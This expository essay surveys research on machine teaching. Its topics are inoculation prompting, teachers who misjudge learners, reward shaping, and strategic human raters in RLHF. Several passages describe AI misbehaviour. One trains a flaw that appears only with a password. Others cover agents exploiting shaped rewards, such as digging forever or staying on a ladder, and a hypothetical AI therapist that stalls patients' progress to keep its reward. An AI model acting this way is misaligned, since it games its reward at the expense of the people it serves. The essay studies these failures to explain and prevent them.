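If every example contains the request, the data never show how the model should behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the request in most examples but omit it from a small set that they are confident is free of the flaw. These clean examples instead get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions not to show the flaw. These examples show that the wanted trait should appear without the request, and that the flaw shouldn't appear just because a prompt resembles the request.

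They tested this on six combinations of a model and a pair of traits, including French paired with capital letters and technical vocabulary paired with harmful financial advice. Only 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In all six cases, prompts that didn't ask for the flaw produced it less often than after ordinary inoculation. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples with the request kept in every prompt helped too, but less, so the contrast between prompts also mattered.

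Sorting the examples doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the mistakes put clean examples among the flawed ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this, it made little difference, but when they put flawed examples in the clean set, the flaw spread much more. This was despite the first kind of mistake affecting three times as much of the training at the same error rate, according to their shorter account of the work. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore treat it as flawed.

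The model still shows the flaw when someone uses the original request. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues made half of the training answers to that request clean, the flaw appeared about half as strongly. They also trained the model to show the flaw mainly when the request included a password, which a company could delete from users' messages before they reach the model.

Training on clean examples alone still left less of the flaw than inoculation did when prompts didn't request it. But that took 20 times as many different clean examples, and a developer who had them wouldn't need inoculation.

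## When the teacher is wrong about the learner

A developer who uses inoculation has to predict which instruction will bring out a flaw in a particular model. Every other form of tailoring also depends on assumptions about the learner, which may be wrong. A teacher can misjudge what the learner already believes, how quickly it updates, or how it represents the task. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) worked out how much each of these errors can harm teaching.

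### Beliefs and speed

Their learner chooses among a finite set of hypotheses, such as possible rules for telling moths from butterflies. Each hypothesis h starts with a score Q₀(h). When the teacher shows a correctly labelled example, the learner multiplies the score of every hypothesis that gets it wrong by 1 − η and leaves the other scores alone. After a set of examples S, the score is therefore

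Q(h | S) = Q₀(h) × (1 − η)^(number of examples in S that h gets wrong).

The learner classifies something by picking a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score. The learning rate η is above 0 and at most 1. When η is 1, a single contradiction eliminates a hypothesis, as it does for the consistent learners of Goldman and Kearns. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error down to ε.

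Suppose she misjudges the starting scores, with estimates that are too low by at most a fraction δ₁ and too high by at most a fraction δ₂. The first theorem of Devidze and colleagues guarantees that the learner's error will still be at most

ε × (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

If her estimates are off by up to 20% either way, this comes to 1.5ε. She also wastes few examples, because she gives no more than a fully informed teacher would need to reach an error of ε/1.5.

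A case with only two hypotheses shows why the harm is limited. Suppose every example contradicts the wrong hypothesis, and η is 0.9. The teacher thinks the learner starts by giving each hypothesis 50%, but it gives the wrong one 60%. After one example, the learner's belief in the wrong hypothesis is 13%, when she expects 9%. After two, it is 1.5%, when she expects 1%. Each example shrinks the wrong hypothesis's score by the same factor wherever it started, so the learner's belief in it is never more than 1.5 times what she expects.

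A mistake about η compounds with every example. Suppose the two hypotheses do start level, with scores of 0.5 each, and the teacher assumes that η is 0.9. She stops after one example, expecting the learner's belief in the wrong hypothesis to be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. If η is really 0.1, the belief is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or 47%, and the learner needs 22 examples in all to reach 9%. If she instead assumes that η is 0.1 when it is really 0.9, she gives 22 examples when one would have been enough.

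The second theorem shows that, for any given size of error in η, there are tasks in which the learner's expected error is still at least 1/2 when the teacher stops. There are also tasks in which she gives as many examples as a well-informed teacher would need to get arbitrarily close to zero error.

That is a worst case, so Devidze and colleagues also ran simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies, 67 hypotheses and a true η of 0.5. Teaching still worked well when the estimated starting scores were off by as much as 80%, but overestimating η could leave the learner with a high error. For example, a teacher who assumes an η of 0.9 expects three contradictions to cut a hypothesis's score to a thousandth of its value, when they cut it only to an eighth.

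The first theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the teacher has overlooked one of the learner's beliefs, because it measures her errors proportionally. If she assigns 1% probability to a hypothesis that the learner assigns 50%, the guaranteed limit on the error rises at least fiftyfold. This could easily happen with a language model, which picks up many beliefs from its earlier training that nobody has listed.

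How fast a neural network learns is also hard to judge. Developers set the size of the training steps, but surprising examples change a model more than unsurprising ones, as inoculation shows. So the same number of examples may be too few for one behaviour and too many for another.

### Seeing the task differently

The learner may also describe the items differently from the teacher. An example that contradicts a wrong hypothesis under the teacher's description may then fit that hypothesis under the learner's. With η at 0.5, each such example leaves the hypothesis with twice the score the teacher expects, so after three of them its score is eight times what the teacher expects.

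Devidze and colleagues prove a limit on the error for this case too, provided that small differences in the description change few labels and η is below 1. If N hypotheses start with equal scores, the limit is

(ε + Nδ)/(1 − η)^m.

Here δ is the largest amount by which the teacher misjudges any hypothesis's error rate, and m is the largest number of examples that can mislead her about a single hypothesis. The guarantee is weak, because with 67 hypotheses, misjudging the error rates by just one percentage point allows an error of about 0.67. The simulated learners did much better than the guarantee because the moth and butterfly images were spread out in a way that made small differences fairly harmless.

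Larger differences can matter as much as the teacher's knowledge of the subject. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studied this with items on a grid. The teacher reveals the label of one item from the middle of each class on her own grid. She expects the student to give every other item the label of the nearest revealed one. The student's grid contains the same items, but some have swapped places, so an item from the middle of class A on the teacher's grid may be surrounded by class B items on the student's. Alignment is the degree to which the two grids agree.

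In one experiment, programs taught 480 people to classify blank cells or stick-figure dinosaurs. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 got about the same results as one with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8. But the programs always showed people correct labels. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing the answers they scored people against, so this is only indirect evidence about teachers who make mistakes.

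The pattern was less clear when each class was a column of the grid. Many people didn't classify items by the nearest labelled one, and several filled in the grid with some kind of tiling instead. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people strongly expect classes not to be columns. So a teacher can share a learner's view of the items and still be wrong about its inductive bias.

Tailoring also becomes harder with more learners. In simulations, a teacher knew each student's grid and chose the examples that were best for the class on average. This worked well with one student, but the results dropped quickly as the class grew. The researchers also assigned 1,000 simulated students to 30 teachers. When they sent everyone to the teacher with the fewest errors, students classified 39% of items correctly. When they also took alignment into account, the average was the same, although the best possible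 assignment would have reached 49%. Their estimate of how much each student would learn from each teacher was apparently too rough to capture most of the possible gain.

### Testing the learner

In Devidze and colleagues' simulations, a teacher who was wrong about the learner's learning rate failed mainly because she stopped at the wrong time, and less because she chose poor examples. They suggest that she stop when the learner has actually made enough progress, not when her model predicts that it has. In the case with two hypotheses, she could ask the learner 20 questions after the first example. She would expect about two wrong answers and get nine or ten, so she would know to continue, though the learner would still need all 22 examples.

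Testing can also help a teacher choose what to show next. In *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) study a learner that estimates an average, such as the monthly rent in a city. Suppose the true average is $1,000, and the learner gives its initial guess as much weight as one example. A teacher who thinks the initial guess is $600 shows a rent of $1,400, because the two average $1,000. After that, she shows $1,000 every time.

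If the learner's guess was really $700, the tailored example moves it to $1,050, while a plain example of $1,000 would have moved it only to $850. But if its guess was $900, the tailored example moves it to $1,150, while a plain one would have moved it to $950. After n examples, the errors are

tailored: (learner's guess − teacher's estimate of that guess)/(n + 1)
plain: (learner's guess − true average)/(n + 1).

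Tailoring helps only if the teacher's estimate of the learner's guess is off by less than the guess itself is. It is most likely to do harm when the learner is already nearly right, because even a small error in the teacher's estimate can then be larger than the learner's own error.

A teacher who asks for the learner's current guess before each example can correct her mistakes about the learner as she goes. In one simulation, a teacher who asked reduced the error as much with 4 examples as one who didn't ask did with 20. Melo and colleagues also taught 62 engineering students the average rents in unnamed American cities. Students did significantly better with a program that used every answer to choose the next rent than with one that used only their first three answers. The second program's results were closer to those of random examples. This was a case of substituting, because the program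 told students the rents were real when it had calculated them to correct the students' guesses.

A teacher may not even know which hypotheses the learner considers. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can hamper her. Suppose each fruit has three measurements, all positive if it is ripe and all negative if it isn't. The ripe ones measure (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the unripe ones have the same numbers with minus signs. The learner looks at only one measurement and has to find the threshold between ripe and unripe.

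If the learner uses the first measurement, the teacher only needs to show it (1, 2, 3) and its negative. But a teacher who doesn't know which measurement the learner uses has to show all six fruits. If she leaves out (2, 1, 3), for instance, a learner that uses the second measurement could set its threshold at 1.5 and misclassify that fruit. With k measurements, she needs 2k examples instead of two.

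The teacher can do much better if she can test the learner. In each round of Dasgupta and colleagues' method, she checks the learner's current rule on every item, then keeps doubling the weights of the items it gets wrong until their total weight reaches 1. Items with a high weight are likely to become the next examples. With a million items, a million possible rules and an optimal teaching set of two, she needs at most about 720 examples on average for a 95% chance of success.

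This method requires a huge number of test questions. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner's hypotheses has to test or label every item, since the learner might be wrong about just one. That is feasible with a program but hardly with a person. The teacher also needs to know all the correct answers, so she could train the learner on all of them instead. The method therefore reduces the number of training examples but not the labelling work. On an artificial dataset of 4,000 points, 19 examples in five batches were enough to teach a classifier almost as well as the full set.

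Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher and the learner use different features, and the teacher sets exams to estimate what the learner currently knows. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) allows for a learner that can only approximate the target. It also shows better guarantees for a learner that prefers new hypotheses close to its current one.

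Tests don't show how a model will respond to questions they leave out. For example, models with traits tied to their training prompts can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data.

### Learners that change after the lesson

Even an accurate picture of the learner goes out of date. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) calls the resulting gap teacher-model drift. In its example, a family teaches a robot to set the table. One person teaches it about the cutlery on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. Then the first person teaches it about the mug again.

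Their teachers give comparisons, and each one rules out some reward functions the robot still considers possible. As with the thresholds, a teacher who knows the answer can rule out more per round than a learner that chooses its own questions. In simulation, a teacher who always knew what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds as a robot that asked its own questions. Much of this advantage depends on the teacher keeping track of what the robot has learned, and it shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons.

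Mirenzi and Admoni had the robot correct its teacher's false beliefs about it. Before the teacher continues, the robot states one comparison that it already agrees with, chosen to correct those beliefs as much as possible. They tested this with 101 people who took turns with a simulated teacher. With these targeted statements, the robot ended up closer to the true reward than when it stated nothing or only summarised its own view. In the rounds where people did the teaching, however, the targeted statements worked no better than the summaries.

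Developers also replace learners altogether, often while continuing to use the same data. In active learning, for example, people label the items that the current model is least sure about, so the dataset suits that model. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested whether such datasets also suit other models. One task was to tell subjective statements from objective ones. The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of neural network, after training on a fifth of the available examples.

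| How the examples were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| By the LSTM itself | 87.6% |
| At random | 86.7% |
| By a support vector machine | 86.3% |
| By a convolutional network | 85.8% |

Examples chosen to suit another model were slightly worse than random ones on this task, but often slightly better on others, such as finding names in news articles.

Those models are old, and more recent ones resemble each other more. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that reusing such data among transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, is generally reasonable, but that the benefit can disappear or reverse if the models' inductive biases differ. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that even BERT and ELECTRA, two transformers of similar size, couldn't substitute for each other when choosing data.

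In all these experiments the labels were correct, so choosing examples for the wrong model lowered accuracy by at most a few points. Rewards tailored to an earlier learner can do much more harm.

### Rewarding a step on the way

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse what happens if a learner treats a step towards a goal as valuable in itself. Their example has three states, restated here as a hunt for treasure:

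- Searching earns nothing. Each day, the agent has a 1% chance of finding a place to dig.
- Digging costs 1 per day. After a day of it, the agent can open a chest or keep digging.
- Opening the chest earns 100, and then the agent has to search again.

The best policy is to open the chest as soon as possible. Each round then takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per day.

Suppose the reward function gives 5 for a day of digging, because digging leads to treasure. The policy that is best under the true reward then earns 105 per round, or about 1.03 per day, while an agent that digs forever earns 5 per day. Under the true reward, that agent loses 1 per day, the worst possible result. Any reward for digging above 0.99 has this effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the treasure.

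A reward for digging, like the simulated bird's reward for visiting new places, may well help an agent with little foresight. But an agent that can plan ahead will work out that it should never open the chest, so a reward that helps a learner early in training can make it fail later. A designer who knows that digging is only a means can avoid this with potential-based shaping, which (without a discount) gives no reward for staying in the same state.

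The mistake can also occur when people aren't trying to tailor their feedback. Suppose they compare short clips of the agent. They will probably prefer a clip that ends with the agent digging to one that ends with it searching, because the digging agent is closer to the treasure. Standard reward learning treats their preferences as judgments of only what the agent has earned so far, so it assigns reward to digging itself.

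Marklund and colleagues prove that this can make the learned reward for each state equal its value, meaning how much more than the average the agent can expect to earn from there if it acts optimally. They assume that people judge single steps by the prospects they open up, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. In the treasure hunt, digging scores 97 more than searching, and opening the chest scores only 2 more than digging, so an agent trained on these scores digs forever. Even a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value makes the agent do this.

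Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. It had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It might keep asking patients to resist washing for one minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient would bring it no more reward. A provider would probably notice and fix that fault, but others like it might remain.

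They expect this problem when a goal is hard to revisit but a step towards it is easy to repeat. But their theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to mix reward and value so neatly.

### When a plain report is the safer default

The ridge learner shows when a plain value report is safer. The true slope was 2, and the tailored label of 4 was right for a penalty λ of 1. If λ is actually 0.25, the learner's slope is 3.2 with the tailored label and 1.6 with the correct label of 2. The tailored label brings the slope closer to 2 only if λ is above 0.5.

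The correct label is also easier to reuse, because anyone who has it can multiply it by 1 + λ to get the best label for a new learner. This is a good reason to collect plain reports first and do any tailoring later, on a copy, especially if the data will outlast the learner.

Plain reports are also safer when nobody can test the learner before people rely on it. The rent example gives a rough rule for other cases: a teacher should tailor a signal only if she expects her error about the learner to be smaller than the learner's error that she is trying to correct. If she can test often and change course, she can tailor on weaker evidence because she will discover her mistakes sooner.

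A defender of tailoring can reply that value reports also rest on assumptions about the learner. When someone approves of digging, their approval is partly a prediction that the agent will go on to open the chest. That prediction is sensible for a person but false for an agent that digs forever.

Reward functions that look plain may also be tailored to a particular learner. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers behind eight publications answered, and all of them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their own algorithm learned to drive well enough. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) recommends that an agent treat any reward function it receives only as evidence of what its designer wants. Designers usually have certain training situations in mind,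 so the agent should be cautious in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain.

The reply shows that a report can depend on the learner without anyone noticing, but some reports depend on it much less than others. A rater who praises a promising first paragraph has to guess what the writer will do next, which isn't necessary when judging a finished essay. In the treasure hunt, longer clips alone don't solve the problem, because the agent's future still affects how people judge the end of each clip. Developers could also ask raters two separate questions, how good the result is so far and how promising it looks, and use only the first answer as the reward.

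## When feedback givers want to steer the learner

Asking raters separately how good a result is and how promising it looks helps only if they answer honestly. A rater with a stake in the outcome may instead give whatever answer will move the system toward the behavior she wants.

Suppose three raters think an answer deserves 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and the system takes the mean, 5. If the third rater reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to her true score. If the system took the median (the middle score), her exaggeration would leave the result at 5.

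Now suppose she doesn't want to outweigh the others, but thinks the system learns only 70% of any score it receives. She would again report 10, because 70% of 10 is 7. In both cases she chooses D to maximise V(L(D)), as any learner-aware teacher does. The difference is that V is a goal she shares with the developers when she is teaching, but her own preference, whatever the other raters want, when she is steering. A developer who sees only the 10 can't tell whether she was teaching, steering, or reporting that she loved the answer.

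The median blocks her exaggeration whatever her motive, so it also blocks a correction the system may have needed. The median protects the other raters only if everyone has one vote. If she opens two more accounts and enters an honest 7 from each, the scores are 3, 5, 7, 7 and 7, and the median is 7. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) mentions that this problem matters for voting over the internet.

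### People who know they are training an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people behave differently when an AI will learn from them. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often turn down low ones.

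In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These people rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than those who heard nothing about training. The test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

They might have done this to get better offers later, so a second experiment, with more than 330 people, added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. However, rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, because the researchers paid out only 5% of one randomly chosen round.

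The same researchers report five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), with roughly 200 to 300 people in each. People again gave up money to train a fairer AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Those who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour when they played again later, after being told that their choices would no longer train anything. Tailoring feedback can therefore change the teacher as well as the learner, and her later choices may no longer show what she would have done before.

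People may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says they may just have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, supports this. In that study, the AI learned how to respond to offers, including some that participants would make themselves. People rejected low offers, even though accepting them would have earned money immediately and trained the AI to accept low offers later. They seem to have followed their sense of fairness more than a plan, but their choices still differed from their ordinary behaviour.

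Many people don't adapt at all. In *Opting In?* (2026), the latest study by these researchers, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most skipped the explanation of how. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so the readers may have differed from the others from the start. Either way, a developer who collects such data gets a mixture of ordinary and altered behaviour and can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

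### Users who train their own feeds

People adapt more deliberately when they know something about the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. After a warm-up, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave a third group no information. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the algorithm couldn't cause any difference between the groups.

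In a five-minute session, people who thought likes and dislikes mattered gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The group without information fell in between. People might just have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but the listening-time group's instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes, so this doesn't easily explain why that group gave fewer of them than the group without information.

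Cen and colleagues also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have used some of their listening time to inform the algorithm instead of enjoying the music.

Some participants admitted to giving false likes, not just more likes. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk music. This is substituting, and it makes sense if the algorithm treats a like as a request for similar songs. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't flood them with similar ones. About 47% of participants described doing such things on real platforms. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and the results varied a lot between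 runs.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found a similar share in a survey of TikTok users. Nearly 60% took steps to influence what the app would show them. For example, 21% deliberately watched the kind of video they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. But the survey had only 100 respondents, all from an online marketplace for small jobs, and they were older than typical TikTok users.

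Haupt and colleagues also show in a mathematical model that steering can mean giving up things users enjoy, even if the platform wants exactly what they want. Suppose most users like popular comedy, while a minority likes both comedy and chess. A chess lover may skip comedy clips she would enjoy so that the platform doesn't take her for a typical user and stop showing her chess. Other chess lovers may have to do the same to stay recognisable. Haupt and colleagues note that their model can be seen as a case of CIRL, the game in which a person chooses actions to teach a robot what she wants, so the same theory covers both a woman making paperclips for a robot's benefit and a user gaming a feed.

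Steering one's own feed is mostly harmless to others, and is arguably what the like button is for. Steering causes more conflict when many people train one model, because a rater who moves it towards her own view moves it away from someone else's. At the extreme, people can supply training data to make a system harmful, as Twitter users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

### What voting theory rules out

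Strategic voting is economists' term for misrepresenting your preferences in a vote to get a better result. Some common ways of combining feedback encourage it. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use a voting rule called the Borda count, which in effect gives an answer a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer.

Suppose five raters each compare three answers, A, B and C, in pairs. Three of them rank A first, then B, then C. The other two rank B first, then A, then C. If everyone is honest, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. But if the two B supporters lie only when comparing A with C, claiming to prefer C, then A wins 6 and B comes out ahead.

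It would be convenient to find a rule that never rewards such behaviour, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows how limited the choice is. It applies to rules with three features:

- The rule picks a single winner from at least three options, each of which can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- The result depends only on the rankings, without payments or chance.

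Any such rule is either open to strategic voting or a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

The theorem does not apply when one of these conditions fails. With only two options, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Neither does the median, provided each rater has an ideal score and always prefers a result closer to it. That assumption would fail for a rater who wanted either a very high or a very low score but nothing in between.

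*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical principle that helps explain why the median works. People have no reason to lie if the others' reports fix a menu of possible results for each person, and the rule then picks the result that is best according to that person's own report. Suppose two raters report 3 and 5, and the third's true rating is 7. She can bring about any median from 3 to 5, and reporting 7 gets her 5, the closest to her true rating. With the mean, she can bring about anything from 2.7 to 6, but reporting 7 gets her only 5.

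Developers could try to keep the rule secret, since people find it harder to manipulate a rule they don't know. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to relying on secrecy for computer security, but secrecy often can't be guaranteed. The music experiment also suggests that people form their own theories about an algorithm when nobody explains it to them.

### The price of making RLHF strategyproof

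Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this theory to RLHF. They consider k raters, each with a personal reward function, who compare pairs of outputs. Let J_i(π) be how good policy π is by the standards of rater i. A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater i and whatever the others report,

average J_i(policy trained on i's honest comparisons) ≥ average J_i(policy trained on any other comparisons from i).

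They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating his preference for a feature nobody cares about. For example, if only the answers he favours contain tables, he can outweigh everyone else by pretending to care enormously about tables.

But a strategyproof method can also be very bad for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Suppose ten raters each have a favorite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and an eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to everybody. The eleventh answer is best for the group, but if one rater decides, the result is that rater's favorite, which has an average value of only 0.1.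 Choosing that rater at random is fairer but gives the same average.

To avoid this, they add assumptions and settle for a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It describes outputs by a list of features, such as length or friendliness, and works in four steps:

1. From each rater's comparisons, estimate how much weight that rater gives to every feature.
2. Work out a range of weights that are plausible for each rater, given the limited data.
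3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for all plausible combinations.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a rater can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ is larger when the developer can learn less from the rater's comparisons about some of the policies that might result. If κ stays the same, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit.

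The policy falls short of the best possible one by at most on the order of √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n), where κ* concerns only the best policy. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. With four times as many raters, each has to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

The assumptions are demanding. Rewards have to be weighted sums of known features, and the system must be able to change the average level of each feature independently of the others. For instance, it must be able to make answers longer without making them more detailed. With many raters, the guarantee also requires the median weight to be close to the average. If 40 of 100 raters give a feature a weight of 10 and the rest give it 0, the average is 4 but the median is 0, so the method gives no weight to a feature that matters a great deal to 40% of raters. These results are theorems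 about idealised raters rather than tests with real ones.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. One of their solutions is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two outputs. Exaggeration is then useless, since a vote shows only which output someone prefers. This method too ignores how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a slight preference would defeat 49 who care intensely. A rule that accepted people's reports of how strongly they feel would protect the 49, but would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

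Another approach is to reward people for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody can observe a right answer, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) presents a method intended to give honest workers more influence or pay over time.

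In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) have people do part of the work themselves before a robot takes over. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward this way, they lose more by misleading the robot than they gain. By contrast, the woman who made two items before the robot made up to 100 had little to lose by choosing items for their effect on the robot.

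### What honest reports protect

The most obvious problem with exaggeration is that it makes people's influence unequal. Someone who reports 10 instead of 7 affects the mean more than someone who is honest, and this favors people who understand the system or are less scrupulous.

If raters on both sides exaggerate, the effects may cancel out in the average, but the individual scores no longer show what people think. When the third rater reports 10, the first can report 0 instead of 3, which brings the mean back to 5. The system then learns the same score as it would have from honest reports, but anyone who looks at the data will see scores of 0, 5 and 10 and conclude that people disagree far more than they do.

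Tailored ratings are also harder to pool and check than plain value reports. To judge a tailored 10, an outsider would have to know how the system learns, what the rater expected others to report, and what the rater was trying to achieve.

Even an honest report may not reflect a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In data from RLHF projects, they found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. A strategyproof rule can't fix this, because it only removes a reason to misstate preferences that people already have.

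### Tailoring in one accountable place

A developer could get both honest reports and effective training signals by asking many people for plain value reports, combining them by a published rule, and only then adapting the result to the learner.

Conitzer and colleagues propose something close to the first half of this. In ordinary RLHF, training the reward model combines people's judgements in a way that is hard to see. They suggest combining them explicitly, by having several people rank the same answers and merging the rankings with a chosen voting rule before training. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would score an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the public. They offer both as research proposals and did not test either.

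In the example with three raters, the reports would be 3, 5 and 7, and the published rule would give 5. If the developer finds that the system learns only 70% of any score, it can train the system on 5/0.7, or about 7.1, and keep the 5 on record. A well-meaning rater then has no reason to make the correction herself, and doing so would do harm. If the rater who means 7 reported 10 to make up for the shortfall, the mean would rise to 6, the developer's correction would turn that into 8.6, and the system would learn 6 instead of 5. The developer is also better placed to measure how the system learns, and can redo the correction for the next system.

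Separating the two steps doesn't stop a rater from exaggerating for her own ends. If the published rule is the mean, she can still benefit by reporting 10. The developer therefore also needs either a rule such as the median, which loses information about strong feelings, or enough raters that no individual has much influence. Having many raters doesn't help against organised groups.

A more serious objection is that the arrangement gives the developer more power to steer the learner. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could abuse attempts to correct feedback for human biases "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". Even a reasonable-sounding filter changed 18.6% of the verdicts, so a company that disliked its raters' judgments could look for a filter that reversed them and present the result as quality control.

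One accountable place is therefore better than many hidden ones only if other people can inspect it. At a minimum, the developer would have to preserve the original reports, record every change with a reason, and let outside auditors repeat the calculation. If the developer only rescaled the scores, a program can easily confirm that their order hasn't changed. Substituted signals are harder to audit, because an auditor has to compare the trained system's behaviour with what the raters said they valued. Even a complete record wouldn't reveal steering that happened earlier, when the developer decided whom to ask and which answers to show them.

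The arrangement also works less well when people teach by acting instead of judging. Rejecting a $2 offer or skipping a song is both a real choice and a signal, so there is no separate report to collect. Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms tell users which viewing won't affect their recommendations, so they can watch it freely. A platform could also have one button for "I enjoyed this" and another for "show me more like this". The listener who hated the Blink-182 song could then ask for more punk without pretending to like the song, and would have little reason to lie with the first button as long as the platform ignored it when choosing songs.
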